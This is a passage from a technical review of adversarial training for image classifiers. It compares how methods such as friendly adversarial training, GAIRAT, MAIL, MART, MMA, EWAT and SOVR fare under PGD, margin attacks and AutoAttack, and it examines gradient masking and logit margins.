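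In an extreme case, called catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on the single-step fast gradient sign method can learn to resist that attack and almost nothing else. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a Wide ResNet trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 84.89% of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00% under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255. At 4/255, the same training method gave 61.58% under AutoAttack, so the failure sets in abruptly. The paper's own single-step method avoids the collapse at 8/255, but its accuracy is lower under AutoAttack (42.43%) than under 50 steps of PGD (51.31%).

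Networks trained on multi-step PGD keep most of their resistance against attacks they weren't trained on. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (Levi and Kontorovich, 2023) reports that ordinary adversarial training gave 54.46% accuracy under PGD and 51.52% under AutoAttack, compared with 0% under both for a normally trained network. Overfitting to PGD could therefore explain only the gap of about 3 points between the two attacks.

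### Friendly adversarial training

The most direct statement of the explanation comes from an appendix on friendly adversarial training, the early-stopping method of Zhang and colleagues. Instead of the permitted image with the highest loss, this method looks for the one with the lowest loss among those that the network misclassifies with some confidence:

$$\tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x'} \mathrm{CE}(x', y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathrm{CE}(x', y) - \min_j \mathrm{CE}(x', j) \geq \rho$$

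Here $\mathrm{CE}(x', j)$ is the cross-entropy the image would have if $j$ were its correct class, and $\rho$ is a small positive number. The difference on the left equals $\log p_{\max} - \log p_y$, which is the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The condition therefore requires some wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's logit by at least $\rho$. This is a condition on the margin loss, although the search follows the cross-entropy gradient.

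In practice, the algorithm approximates this with PGD. It starts at the original image and takes cross-entropy steps until the network misclassifies the image, then takes $\tau$ more steps and stops. With $\tau = 0$ it stops at the first error, and with $\tau$ equal to the maximum number of steps it is the same as ordinary PGD. If the network never makes an error, the algorithm runs to the end and returns the last image, as ordinary adversarial training would, so the two methods differ only on images where the attack fools the network.

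Zhang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18 with every $\tau$ from 0 to 10. As $\tau$ rose, accuracy on unaltered images fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first and levelled off at about $\tau = 2$. Most of the steps after the first error therefore seemed to lower accuracy on unaltered images without adding robustness. For their final networks, they started with $\tau = 0$ and raised it by one at set points during training.

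### Larger limits in training

Stopping early also let them train with larger perturbations. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with limits from 0.03 to 0.15 (about 8/255 to 38/255) and tested them all at 8/255. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy against both PGD and margin PGD rose slightly as the training limit increased, then dropped sharply once it passed about 0.06. Networks trained with the friendly method stayed more accurate against PGD. But above a training limit of about 0.075, both kinds of network did badly against margin PGD, and an eight-layer network showed the same weakness.

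According to the appendix, accuracy rises under PGD and falls under margin PGD as the training limit grows. This can only apply to the friendly networks, because ordinary training had already collapsed under both attacks by then. Even among the friendly networks, accuracy with $\tau = 3$ began to drop once the limit exceeded 0.09.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to a mismatch between the attacks. Cross-entropy and the margin loss have different gradients, so the two searches move in different directions and produce differently distributed images. They argue that a larger training limit includes more PGD images, which makes the network better at resisting PGD but not the margin attack. The appendix introduces the Carlini-Wagner attack with a chosen target class, but the experiments replaced the cross-entropy in PGD with the untargeted margin loss. The proposed mismatch therefore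 comes from the difference in losses, not from the choice of a target.

Their Wide ResNets provide exact figures for a limit of 16/255 (0.063), just below the range where the curves diverge. For the networks trained with TRADES, all tested with random starts, the results were:

| Training | No attack | PGD-20 | Margin PGD | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, released network | 84.92% | 57.18% | 54.72% | 2.46 |
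| Friendly TRADES, limit 8/255 | 86.38% | 56.65% | 54.51% | 2.14 |
| Friendly TRADES, limit 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.67% | 54.62% | 3.05 |

Under margin PGD, the friendly network with the larger limit scored 0.1 points lower than the released one. This difference is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.14 points over three training runs, so it isn't evidence of a real decline.

Comparing the two friendly versions is more informative because they differ mainly in the training limit. Doubling it raised accuracy by 1.02 points under PGD and 0.11 points under margin PGD. In the four other such pairs that Zhang and colleagues trained, the larger limit added 1.2 to 3.7 points under PGD and 0.3 to 1.8 under margin PGD. The gain was smaller under margin PGD in all five pairs, but always positive. So a larger limit, up to 16/255, made the friendly networks somewhat more resistant to both attacks.

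Modestly raising the training limit also helps against much stronger attacks. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) raised the limit in ordinary adversarial training from 8/255 to 9.6/255. Accuracy at 8/255 rose from 50.80% to 51.81% under a combination of strong attacks, including a multi-target one.

### Why the mismatch is hard to establish from these curves

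Zhang and colleagues trained every network in the experiment with cross-entropy PGD or with TRADES, which uses a closely related loss. They varied the training limit but never trained on margin examples, so the curves cannot show whether the training loss caused the weakness under margin PGD.

In the ResNet-18 experiment, the step size changed along with the limit. Each PGD step was a tenth of the training limit, so the steps grew from 0.8 colour levels at the smallest limit to almost 4 at the largest. Larger steps overshoot the decision boundary by more and make it harder to stop just after the first error. The claim about "more" PGD images is also doubtful, because training makes one altered image per photograph in each pass through the data, whatever the limit. A larger limit spreads the same number of images over a larger region.

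The two losses are also more closely related than the word "mismatch" suggests. Cross-entropy is an increasing function of a softened version of the margin loss:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \log(1 + e^{s}), \qquad s = \log \sum_{i \neq y} e^{z_i} - z_y$$

The margin loss uses the highest wrong logit, while $s$ uses a smooth maximum over all the wrong logits. $s$ is never below the margin loss and, with ten classes, exceeds it by at most $\log 9$, or about 2.2. PGD that raises $s$ takes the same signed steps as cross-entropy PGD, apart from rounding. The step directions for $s$ and the margin loss differ appreciably only when several wrong classes have similar logits, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened in their networks.

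*MMA Training* (2018) uses this softened margin to analyse how adversarial training affects the distance between an image and the decision boundary. If the training limit is smaller than that distance, training with the margin loss increases a lower bound on the distance, which tends to push the boundary away. Training with cross-entropy does approximately the same if the limit is also smaller than the distance at which $s$ reaches zero. This second distance is the shorter one, because $s$ is never below the margin loss. If the limit is too large, training increases only an upper bound, and the boundary may not move away.

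With a training limit of 0.075, more than twice the test limit, many images probably fall into the second case. Robustness at 8/255 could then stagnate or decline, whichever loss the trainer uses. This would explain the poor results under margin PGD without any mismatch, but not why accuracy kept rising under PGD. If PGD finds fewer errors while another attack at the same limit finds more, PGD must be missing a growing number of them. Either gradient masking or the difference in direction that Zhang and colleagues proposed could cause that. Running a multi-target attack on the same networks with both cross-entropy and the margin would have helped distinguish these two causes.

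### A weaker training attack can widen the gap by itself

An independent test of friendly training suggests that the strength of the training attack matters even when its loss and limit stay the same. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 for 110 passes through the data, with the limit always at 8/255. The friendly networks started with $\tau = 0$, and the first column gives the passes at which $\tau$ rose by one.

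| Training | No attack | PGD-10 | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% | 5.07 |
| Friendly, passes 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.60% | 6.05 |
| Friendly, passes 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% | 7.18 |
| Friendly, passes 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% | 6.94 |

Early stopping raised the friendly networks' accuracy on unaltered images by 3 to 4 points. It lowered their accuracy by less than one point under PGD, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues saved each network at the point in training where its PGD-10 accuracy was highest, which may have slightly inflated the PGD results.

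All four networks trained on cross-entropy gradients, so a change of loss cannot explain the difference between them. The friendly networks trained on milder PGD images, and the gap still grew, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the appendix's argument about additional PGD images.

Weak attacks early in training seem to do little harm. When Pang and colleagues raised the limit gradually from zero over the first 10 to 20 passes and then trained at full strength, AutoAttack accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of the ordinary network's. Friendly training, by contrast, kept stopping attacks early until the end, and the schedules that delayed the increases in $\tau$ gave slightly lower AutoAttack accuracy. These differences are small and come from single networks, but they fit the idea that stopping each search just past the boundary teaches the network to make the first error harder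 to reach along PGD's usual path, while errors along other paths may remain easy to reach.

### Training on the margin loss

If mismatched gradients cause the gap, training on margin examples should help a network resist margin attacks. There is also a theoretical reason to expect a wider benefit, because the image with the highest margin loss is misclassified whenever any permitted image is. Robey and colleagues showed that the image with the highest cross-entropy may be classified correctly even when another permitted image is misclassified.

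In 2020, Gowal and colleagues tested this by training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and changing the loss that the training attack maximises. They still updated the weights using cross-entropy or the TRADES loss. The attack in TRADES normally maximises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the predicted probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. Every training attack had 10 steps.

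They tested each network with 40 steps of margin PGD and with a much stronger combination of Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, and the MultiTargeted attack with ten starts of 200 steps.

| Weights learn from | Training attack maximises | Margin PGD | Strong combination | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Cross-entropy | 53.87% | 50.80% | 3.07 |
| Cross-entropy | Margin | 54.72% | 48.79% | 5.93 |
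| TRADES | Kullback-Leibler | 53.85% | 51.91% | 1.94 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 54.19% | 52.76% | 1.43 |
| TRADES | Margin | 54.47% | 51.28% | 3.19 |

In ordinary adversarial training, switching the training attack to the margin loss raised accuracy under margin PGD by 0.85 points but lowered it under the strong combination by 2.01. Chance is unlikely to explain the decline, since ten networks trained the ordinary way had a standard deviation of 0.23 points under the strong attacks. With 500,000 additional training images, the gain under margin PGD shrank to 0.07 points and the loss under the strong combination grew to 3.23. With TRADES, the effect was smaller but in the same direction.

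This partly fits the mismatch explanation, since the network did best under the kind of attack it had trained on and the advantage did not carry over to other attacks. But the gain under margin PGD was small, and training on the margin loss made the worst-case result worse. If the only problem were that training on cross-entropy examples doesn't prepare a network for margin attacks, margin training should also have helped against MultiTargeted, which uses a margin loss.

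Gowal and colleagues interpret the larger differences as gradient masking. This could possibly happen through a decoy class. The margin loss raises only the current runner-up, so a network could lower its training loss by keeping in second place a harmless class that gets close to the true class but cannot overtake it within the limit. Margin PGD would then keep pushing towards that class, while a search aimed at another class could still succeed. Cross-entropy makes such a decoy less effective because it spreads its weight over all the wrong classes.

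The published comparison does not prove this mechanism, because it combines the strong attacks into one figure. If MultiTargeted caused the extra errors, a decoy would explain them well. If Auto-PGD with cross-entropy caused them, the result would look more like the reverse of the original gap, with a network trained on one loss failing under the other. The comparison also lists no separate result for cross-entropy PGD, so it does not show whether margin training narrows the difference between the usual PGD and CW columns. Margin training could narrow that difference and still leave the network less robust.

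Cross-entropy was the better loss for the training attack in both settings without additional data. Combining it with TRADES gave the highest accuracy under the strong attacks and the smallest difference between the two tests. With the additional images, TRADES did slightly better with its usual Kullback-Leibler attack (59.45%) than with cross-entropy (58.98%).

Margin losses may be more useful when the training attack has only one step. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) reports that single-step training on margin examples gave a flatter loss surface around a test image than training on cross-entropy examples, and that the improvement was smaller with multi-step training. However, the evidence is a set of loss-surface plots, and a flat cross-entropy surface can also make it harder for a gradient attack to find errors.

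In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) trained networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, using 40 steps of PGD with either cross-entropy or the Carlini-Wagner loss. Testing each network under both losses would have shown whether its robustness depended on the loss it had trained on, but they did not pursue that question. They studied whether the networks' gradients identify the pixels that matter for a classification, which they measured by removing pixels and retraining, and compared the result with accuracy on unaltered images.

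### Training on chosen targets

Adversarial training may also need targeted gradients, since multi-target attacks find errors that untargeted ones miss. Levi and Kontorovich tested a simple version of this idea on CIFAR-10 by replacing the untargeted training attack with PGD towards a random wrong class. They did this in ordinary adversarial training, in TRADES and in their own method. Their method gives each class a second output for its altered images, making 20 outputs in total, and uses the larger of the two as the class's final score. With this method, they also tried targeting the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

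| Training method | Untargeted attack | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.52% | 45.94% | – |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 52.32% | – |
| Levi and Kontorovich's method | 44.13% | 40.08% | 34.42% |

Random targets lowered robust accuracy in all three cases, by 5.58 points in ordinary training and 0.76 in TRADES. The small TRADES difference may partly reflect other training settings, because the baseline's 84.92% accuracy on unaltered images exactly matches that of the released TRADES network. But accuracy on unaltered images rose by almost 3 points in ordinary training and by about 1 point in TRADES. In Levi and Kontorovich's own method, it rose from 92.18% with untargeted training to 95.01% with random targets and 95.67% with the least likely targets.

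One would expect that trade from a weaker training attack. For a given image, most random targets are out of reach, so training on them teaches the network little about the boundary that an attacker would cross. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) found that PGD with random targets also broke fewer images than untargeted PGD at test time. The result for ordinary training therefore shows only that aiming each search at one random class is inefficient, not that targeted gradients are harmful in themselves.

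Targeted training did not prepare networks better than untargeted training for AutoAttack, which relies heavily on targeted attacks. This counts against a simple version of the overfitting explanation, in which networks mainly learn to resist the kind of attack they trained on.

Levi and Kontorovich nevertheless use that explanation for their own method, whose accuracy fell from 54.61% under PGD to 40.08% under AutoAttack. They suggest that the outputs for altered images had become oriented towards PGD. But their network had 55.38% accuracy under 100 steps of margin PGD and 54.91% under 100 steps of cross-entropy PGD, though it had trained on neither of these untargeted attacks. Changing the loss made almost no difference, so most of the 14-point fall must come from something else in AutoAttack, such as its targets or its search without gradients. Gradient masking in the untargeted attacks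 is a more likely cause than resistance to only one loss.

A better test of targeted training would try several classes for each image and keep the most damaging result. *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared the losses using 20 steps of PGD per run. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was 48.27% with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the untargeted margin loss and 51.36% with a separate margin search for each target. Training on examples from the separate searches would add targets without weakening the attack, but running nine searches per image takes a lot of computation.

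Gao and colleagues reduce the computation by ranking the wrong classes by their scores on the unaltered image, attacking the highest-ranked ones in turn and stopping at the first success. Their three-target version took about 3% as long as AutoAttack on a ResNet-18, or roughly twice as long as PGD-20. They propose using the method to generate training examples as well as to test networks. If the network misclassifies an image after the first search, the method takes no more computation than an untargeted attack. It runs extra searches only on images the network still classifies correctly, where an untargeted training attack may have missed an error.

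## Why can giving hard examples more weight help against PGD and hurt against stronger attacks?

Ordinary adversarial training makes the least progress on the images that are hardest to defend. *MMA Training* followed 500 CIFAR-10 training images and estimated each one's distance from the decision boundary. After training with an L2 limit of 2.5, 37.8% of them were still misclassified or less than 0.05 from the boundary, while some others had moved farther from it than the limit required. Several methods therefore give the hard images more weight. Most keep the usual PGD training attack, so their effect must come from how the network learns from the altered images.

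### How the methods single out hard images

The best-known method is GAIRAT, from largely the same group as friendly adversarial training. *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that even large networks lack the capacity to fit all their adversarial training images and should spend it on images near the boundary. It estimates how near an image is by counting the PGD steps, $\kappa$ out of a maximum of $K$, for which the network still classifies it correctly. The image's weight in the loss is

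$$w = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5\,(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

With ten steps and $\lambda = 3$, an image that the network misclassifies from the start has a weight of almost exactly 1. An image that stays correctly classified for eight steps has a weight of 0.5, and one that stays correctly classified for all ten has a weight of 0.018. With $\lambda = -1$, which the paper also used, this last image has a weight of 0.000006. GAIRAT divides the weights by their sum over the batch, which increases the influence of hard images and reduces that of easy ones. Early in training, it weights all images equally.

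On a Wide ResNet, GAIRAT raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 51.96% to 57.81%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell by about one point.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*, objected that a step count is coarse and depends on the path the attack takes. They give the example of an image that survived 50 steps of PGD, whose loss had stopped rising after step 14. GAIRAT would treat this image as safe, but PGD with momentum and an adaptive step size fooled the network at step 15. Their own method, MAIL (margin-aware instance reweighting learning), uses the margin between two probabilities on the altered image $x'$:

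$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\gamma (m_p - \beta)}}, \qquad m_p = p_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} p_i(x')$$

This is the same S-shaped curve as GAIRAT's, but it uses the probability margin instead of the step count. Wang and colleagues set $\gamma = 10$ and $\beta = -0.5$. An image on the boundary then gets about 22,000 times as much weight as one that the network classifies correctly with complete confidence.

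MART leaves the cross-entropy on altered images unweighted and adds a penalty on the strongest wrong class. It applies its weight, $1 - p_y(x)$, to a third term, which measures how much the predicted probabilities change between the unaltered and the altered image. This term therefore nearly vanishes for images that the network classifies correctly and confidently.

Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image its own perturbation size. For a correctly classified image, it runs PGD, then searches along the line from the original through the PGD result for the point where the network's prediction is about to change. The network trains on that boundary image unless it is farther from the original than a set threshold. Training on boundary images alone made the loss surface so flat that PGD had trouble finding those images, so MMA also includes a loss on unaltered images.

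Kim, Tack and colleagues (2021) proposed EWAT in *Entropy Weighted Adversarial Training*. It gives more weight to images with uncertain predictions, measuring uncertainty by the entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is highest when all classes are equally probable. According to *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022), EWAT divides each image's entropy by the batch average and adds the result to a base weight of 1. The average weight is therefore 2, so even the easiest image keeps at least half the average, whereas GAIRAT and MAIL can reduce its weight almost to nothing.

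### Gains under PGD, losses under AutoAttack

Kanai and colleagues trained all these methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and tested them against perturbations of up to 8/255. Their own method, SOVR, changes the loss function for hard images instead of giving their loss a different weight. Both PGD attacks in the table used 100 steps, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training | No attack | Cross-entropy PGD | Margin PGD | AutoAttack | PGD minus AutoAttack (points) |
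|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.6% | 52.5% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 4.5 |
| MART | 78.3% | 54.0% | 48.7% | 46.9% | 7.1 |
| MMA | 85.5% | 51.6% | 51.0% | 37.2% | 14.4 |
| GAIRAT | 78.7% | 62.0% | 40.0% | 37.7% | 24.3 |
| MAIL | 79.5% | 55.0% | 42.1% | 39.6% | 15.4 |
| EWAT | 82.8% | 52.3% | 50.4% | 48.2% | 4.1 |
| SOVR | 81.9% | 50.9% | 51.5% | 49.4% | 1.5 |

Compared with ordinary training, GAIRAT gained 9.5 points under cross-entropy PGD and lost 10 under both margin PGD and AutoAttack. MAIL gained 2.5 points under cross-entropy PGD and lost about 8 under the other two attacks. For both methods, margin PGD leaves accuracy only 2 to 3 points higher than AutoAttack does, so changing the attack's loss is enough to expose nearly all of the weakness. MART shows the same pattern, with smaller gains and losses.

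MMA, by contrast, gained nothing under PGD on this dataset and did slightly better than ordinary training under margin PGD, but AutoAttack lowered its accuracy by a further 14 points. Each untargeted attack therefore failed on nearly 30% of the images that AutoAttack made the network misclassify. When Kanai and colleagues ran the parts of AutoAttack separately, MMA withstood Square Attack, which uses no gradients, but not the other parts. *MMA Training* had checked for gradient masking with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's scores, and found that it never succeeded where PGD had failed. That check probably would not have found this weakness, because in the tests by Kanai and colleagues MMA's accuracy was higher under SPSA (56.3%) than under PGD.

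SPSA is more informative about GAIRAT. It reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 47.4%, almost 15 points lower than under PGD. SPSA has no direct access to the gradients, so it should normally be the weaker attack, as it was on the ordinary network. Kanai and colleagues conclude that methods that favour hard images, which they call importance-aware, obfuscate gradients. But margin PGD, which also uses gradients, reduced GAIRAT's accuracy to 40.0%, so it is specifically the cross-entropy gradient that is misleading.

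The results from testing each part of AutoAttack separately fit this reading. Almost all the importance-aware networks were more accurate than networks trained the ordinary way under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, but less accurate under whichever part was strongest. SOVR had the highest accuracy under the two parts that try nine targets.

The pattern varies between datasets. On SVHN, MMA gained 14.4 points under PGD and lost 4.6 under AutoAttack, while MART gained under both. On CIFAR-100, GAIRAT and MAIL were worse than ordinary training even under PGD.

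The size of MAIL's loss is also uncertain. Wang and colleagues, who also tested a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measured 44.2% accuracy under AutoAttack for MAIL and 44.9% for ordinary training, a loss of 0.7 points compared with 8.4 in the other paper. The two papers give opposite signs for $\beta$, which could mean that they trained differently or just used different conventions in the code. Both found a large loss for GAIRAT, which Wang and colleagues put at 11.6 points.

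*Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* reports in an appendix that accuracy fell to around 40% under a Carlini-Wagner attack, for both GAIRAT and ordinary adversarial training. It attributes the drop to training on PGD and testing with another attack, and the same research group had already given this explanation for friendly adversarial training. The mismatch might explain why both networks lose accuracy when the attack changes, but not why GAIRAT loses so much more, since both networks trained on PGD images.

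*Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) argues that an image can be hard to defend against one attack and easy against another, so weights based on PGD may favour the wrong images. Its method generates both PGD and CW examples during training and weights each by its own vulnerability. This raised accuracy considerably under both attacks but only slightly under AutoAttack, so better weights for the attacks used in training brought little general robustness.

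### Multiplying the logits by ten

A small change to PGD reveals GAIRAT's weakness. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, multiplied all the logits by a constant before computing the attack's cross-entropy loss. With a constant of 10, GAIRAT's accuracy under PGD-20 was 43.89%, compared with the published 53.76%. With 40 steps and five starts, it was 43.27% instead of 50.32%. Without the scaling, even 200 very small steps barely lowered the accuracy, so adding steps, a common check for a weak attack, would have missed the problem.

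The same scaling made the attack weaker against networks trained with ordinary and friendly adversarial training. Hitaj and colleagues tried constants from 0.01 to 100, and both networks had their lowest accuracy at 1, which is plain PGD. The size of the effect is less clear because their table compares different networks. For ordinary training, it lists 46.73% without scaling, from the GAIRAT paper's own network, and 52.61% with scaling, from the public network of Mądry and colleagues.

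Hitaj and colleagues suggest that multiplying the logits restores a gradient that GAIRAT had weakened, and they cite Croce and Hein's experiment on logit size. But Croce and Hein divided the logits to undo saturation, and multiplying them makes saturation worse. A stronger gradient would also make little difference to PGD, because PGD's steps use only the gradient's sign, and the gradient's size has no effect on that unless it rounds to zero.

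The change in direction is a better explanation. As the constant grows, the cross-entropy gradient turns towards the margin gradient, because the runner-up receives more of the weight on wrong classes. Suppose the true class has logit 1, the runner-up 0.8 and the other eight classes 0.3. In plain PGD, the runner-up receives only 17% of that weight. Multiplying the logits by ten raises its share to 95%, while the true class's probability is 0.88, still far from saturation. The scaled attack is then practically margin PGD, which GAIRAT resists poorly.

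Turning the attack towards the margin does little harm to a network with larger differences between its logits, because plain PGD already concentrates on the leading wrong classes. It should even make the attack slightly worse, since margin PGD is about one point weaker than cross-entropy PGD on the public network of Mądry and colleagues. Saturation weakens the attack further. Rounding sets in once the true class leads by about 17 after the logits are multiplied by ten, or 1.7 before. On the Wide ResNets that Kanai and colleagues trained, the true class led by an average of 7.0 on altered training images after ordinary training and by 0.7 after GAIRAT. Multiplying by ten raises these averages to 70, far above the point where rounding sets in, and 7, well below it.

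Friendly adversarial training is probably an extreme case of saturation. Its accuracy was 68.63% under 20 scaled steps and 69.30% under the attack with 40 steps and five starts. So much extra computation did not lower accuracy, so the attack had most likely stalled.

### Small margins

To find the cause of the vulnerability, Kanai and colleagues examined the logit margins of altered training images. After ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a histogram of these margins has two peaks, one at large margins for easy images and one near zero for hard images. After MART, MMA, GAIRAT or MAIL, only a sharp peak near zero remains. These methods had mainly let the easy images move closer to the boundary, without moving the hard ones away from it.

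A bound connects margins to robustness. Suppose that the logit of class $i$ changes by at most $L_i$ times the size of the perturbation, measured in L-infinity. $L_i$ is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how steep the function can be. An attacker with limit $\varepsilon$ can then lower the true class's logit by at most $L_y \varepsilon$ and raise any wrong class's logit by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest constant. The prediction is therefore safe from every permitted change if

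$$z_y(x) - \max_{i \neq y} z_i(x) \;\geq\; \varepsilon \left(L_y + \max_i L_i\right)$$

A network can satisfy this condition with a large margin or with logits that change little when the image changes. A large margin alone doesn't show that a network is robust. Multiplying every logit by ten makes the margin ten times larger, but the Lipschitz constants grow by the same factor, and the attacker can fool the network on exactly the same images as before. An image that fails the condition may still be safe.

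The averages that Kanai and colleagues report include several cases where a larger margin did not come with more robustness. They measured margins on altered training images at the end of training but accuracy at the checkpoint that did best under PGD, so small differences mean little.

| Dataset and network | Training | Average logit margin | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 3.66 | 48.0% |
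| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | EWAT | 2.25 | 48.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | MMA | 2.73 | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | MAIL | 0.20 | 43.3% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | EWAT | 9.32 | 47.6% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | SOVR | 7.59 | 48.5% |

The margin can be used to find a single network's vulnerable images, even though it cannot be used to rank two networks. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) found that, in almost all the robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks it examined, images with smaller logit margins also lay closer to the decision boundary.

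To take the slopes into account, Kanai and colleagues replaced the Lipschitz constants, which are hard to compute for deep networks, with the size of the logit gradients at each image. They then counted the images whose margin was too small for the condition. Methods with many such images had low accuracy under AutoAttack. Most importance-aware methods had more such images than ordinary training, and SOVR had fewer. A gradient at one point can be smaller than the steepest slope nearby, so this count is an estimate and no longer comes with a guarantee.

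The gradients also help explain why PGD overestimates the robustness of GAIRAT and MAIL. These two networks had the smallest cross-entropy gradients of all the networks compared, although the gradients of their individual logits were not small. When many classes have similar probabilities, the cross-entropy gradient averages the directions towards all of them, and those directions can partly cancel, as left and right did in the three-class example of Robey and colleagues. PGD follows this averaged gradient, while an attack that concentrates on one wrong class still has a large gradient to follow.

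### Does neglecting easy images cause the damage?

*Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) also found that GAIRAT and MAIL improve on ordinary training under PGD but do much worse under CW and AutoAttack. It suggests that this may be because both methods reduce the influence of less vulnerable images too far. Its own weighting method keeps more of that influence. Under AutoAttack, a Wide ResNet trained with this method was 9.6 points more accurate than one trained with GAIRAT.

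Combining these methods with TRADES gives similar evidence. The GAIRAT version weights the cross-entropy term for unaltered images, which greatly reduces that term for easy images, while the MAIL version weights only the penalty on changed predictions. Wang and colleagues measured 48.1% accuracy under AutoAttack for plain TRADES, 44.4% for the GAIRAT version and 50.6% for the MAIL version. The two versions also measure hardness differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing the cross-entropy term, but it shows that favouring hard images can be compatible with better results under strong attacks.

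More training data may also limit the damage. Hitaj and colleagues report 59% accuracy under AutoAttack for a GAIRAT network trained with the additional images of Carmon and colleagues. Carmon and colleagues' own network, trained without GAIRAT's weighting, had 59.53%.

### High-entropy outputs

Kim and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of GAIRAT and MART to predictions with high entropy. They argue that a small change can easily flip the label when the network spreads its probability over many classes. EWAT therefore gives images with high-entropy predictions extra weight during training.

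High entropy and small margins usually occur together, because nearly equal logits produce both, but an example can have a small margin without high entropy. If the true class has logit 1 and all nine wrong classes have 0.9, the entropy is 2.30, almost the maximum for ten classes. If one wrong class has 0.9 and the other eight have −3, the entropy is only 1.05. The margin is 0.1 in both cases, so an attacker needs to close the same gap. Entropy also depends on the scale of the logits, as the margin does, so multiplying the logits by ten lowers the entropy without making the network any more robust.

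Entropy may explain the gap between the attacks better than it explains robustness itself. When a prediction has high entropy, cross-entropy PGD pushes toward many classes at once, and its direction differs most from that of margin PGD. But whether any attack can succeed depends on the margins and how quickly the logits change.

EWAT's results do little to settle this question. Under AutoAttack, it scored 2 points higher than ordinary training on SVHN, but was within 0.3 points of it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. EWAT avoids the large drops seen with GAIRAT and MAIL, which could be because it targets high entropy or because it never takes most of the weight away from easy images.

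### A loss that enlarges the margins

SOVR stands for switching one-versus-the-rest. In each batch, it ranks the altered images by logit margin and applies a different loss to those with the smallest margins, 40% of the batch in the CIFAR-10 experiment with a ResNet-18. The rest keep the ordinary cross-entropy at full weight. The one-versus-the-rest loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

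$$\mathrm{OVR} = \log\left(1 + e^{-z_y}\right) + \sum_{i \neq y} \log\left(1 + e^{z_i}\right)$$

It is never smaller than the cross-entropy. To show why it produces larger margins, Kanai and colleagues analysed a simplified problem with one image, whose logits all start at zero and move freely down the gradient of the loss. The wrong classes then share the same logit. With $w$ for the weight on the loss, $K$ for the number of classes and $m$ for the logit margin, the margin grows at these rates once it is large:

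$$\text{cross-entropy: } \frac{dm}{dt} \approx wK e^{-m}, \qquad \text{OVR: } \frac{dm}{dt} \approx 2w e^{-m/2}$$

Both rates shrink as the margin grows, but the OVR rate shrinks much more slowly. After a long time $t$, the margin is about $\log(wKt)$ under cross-entropy and about $2\log(wt)$ under OVR, so the OVR margin approaches twice the cross-entropy margin. A larger weight cannot make up the difference in this problem, because giving an image ten times the weight adds only $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to its eventual margin under cross-entropy. This may explain why GAIRAT and MAIL do so little for hard images even with extreme weights.

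Real networks cannot move each logit freely, but the prediction held up fairly well. In adversarial training with a ResNet-18, OVR's average margins were 1.87 times as large as cross-entropy's on CIFAR-10 and 1.56 times as large on CIFAR-100.

Larger margins were again not enough to ensure robustness. Applying OVR to every image gave the largest margins on CIFAR-10, but accuracy under AutoAttack was highest when only 40% of the images received it. Above 40%, the gap between training and test accuracy grew, which Kanai and colleagues interpret as overfitting. SOVR's logit gradients were about the same size as those of ordinary training, so its larger margins were a real improvement and not just a change of scale.

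Among the seven methods in the ResNet-18 comparison, SOVR had the lowest accuracy under cross-entropy PGD, so an evaluator with only those results would have discarded it. But it had the highest accuracy under both margin PGD and AutoAttack. Under AutoAttack, it beat ordinary training by 1.4 points with the ResNet-18 and by 1.6 points with a Wide ResNet trained with a million generated images.

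## Why can smoothed labels raise accuracy under PGD without adding robustness?

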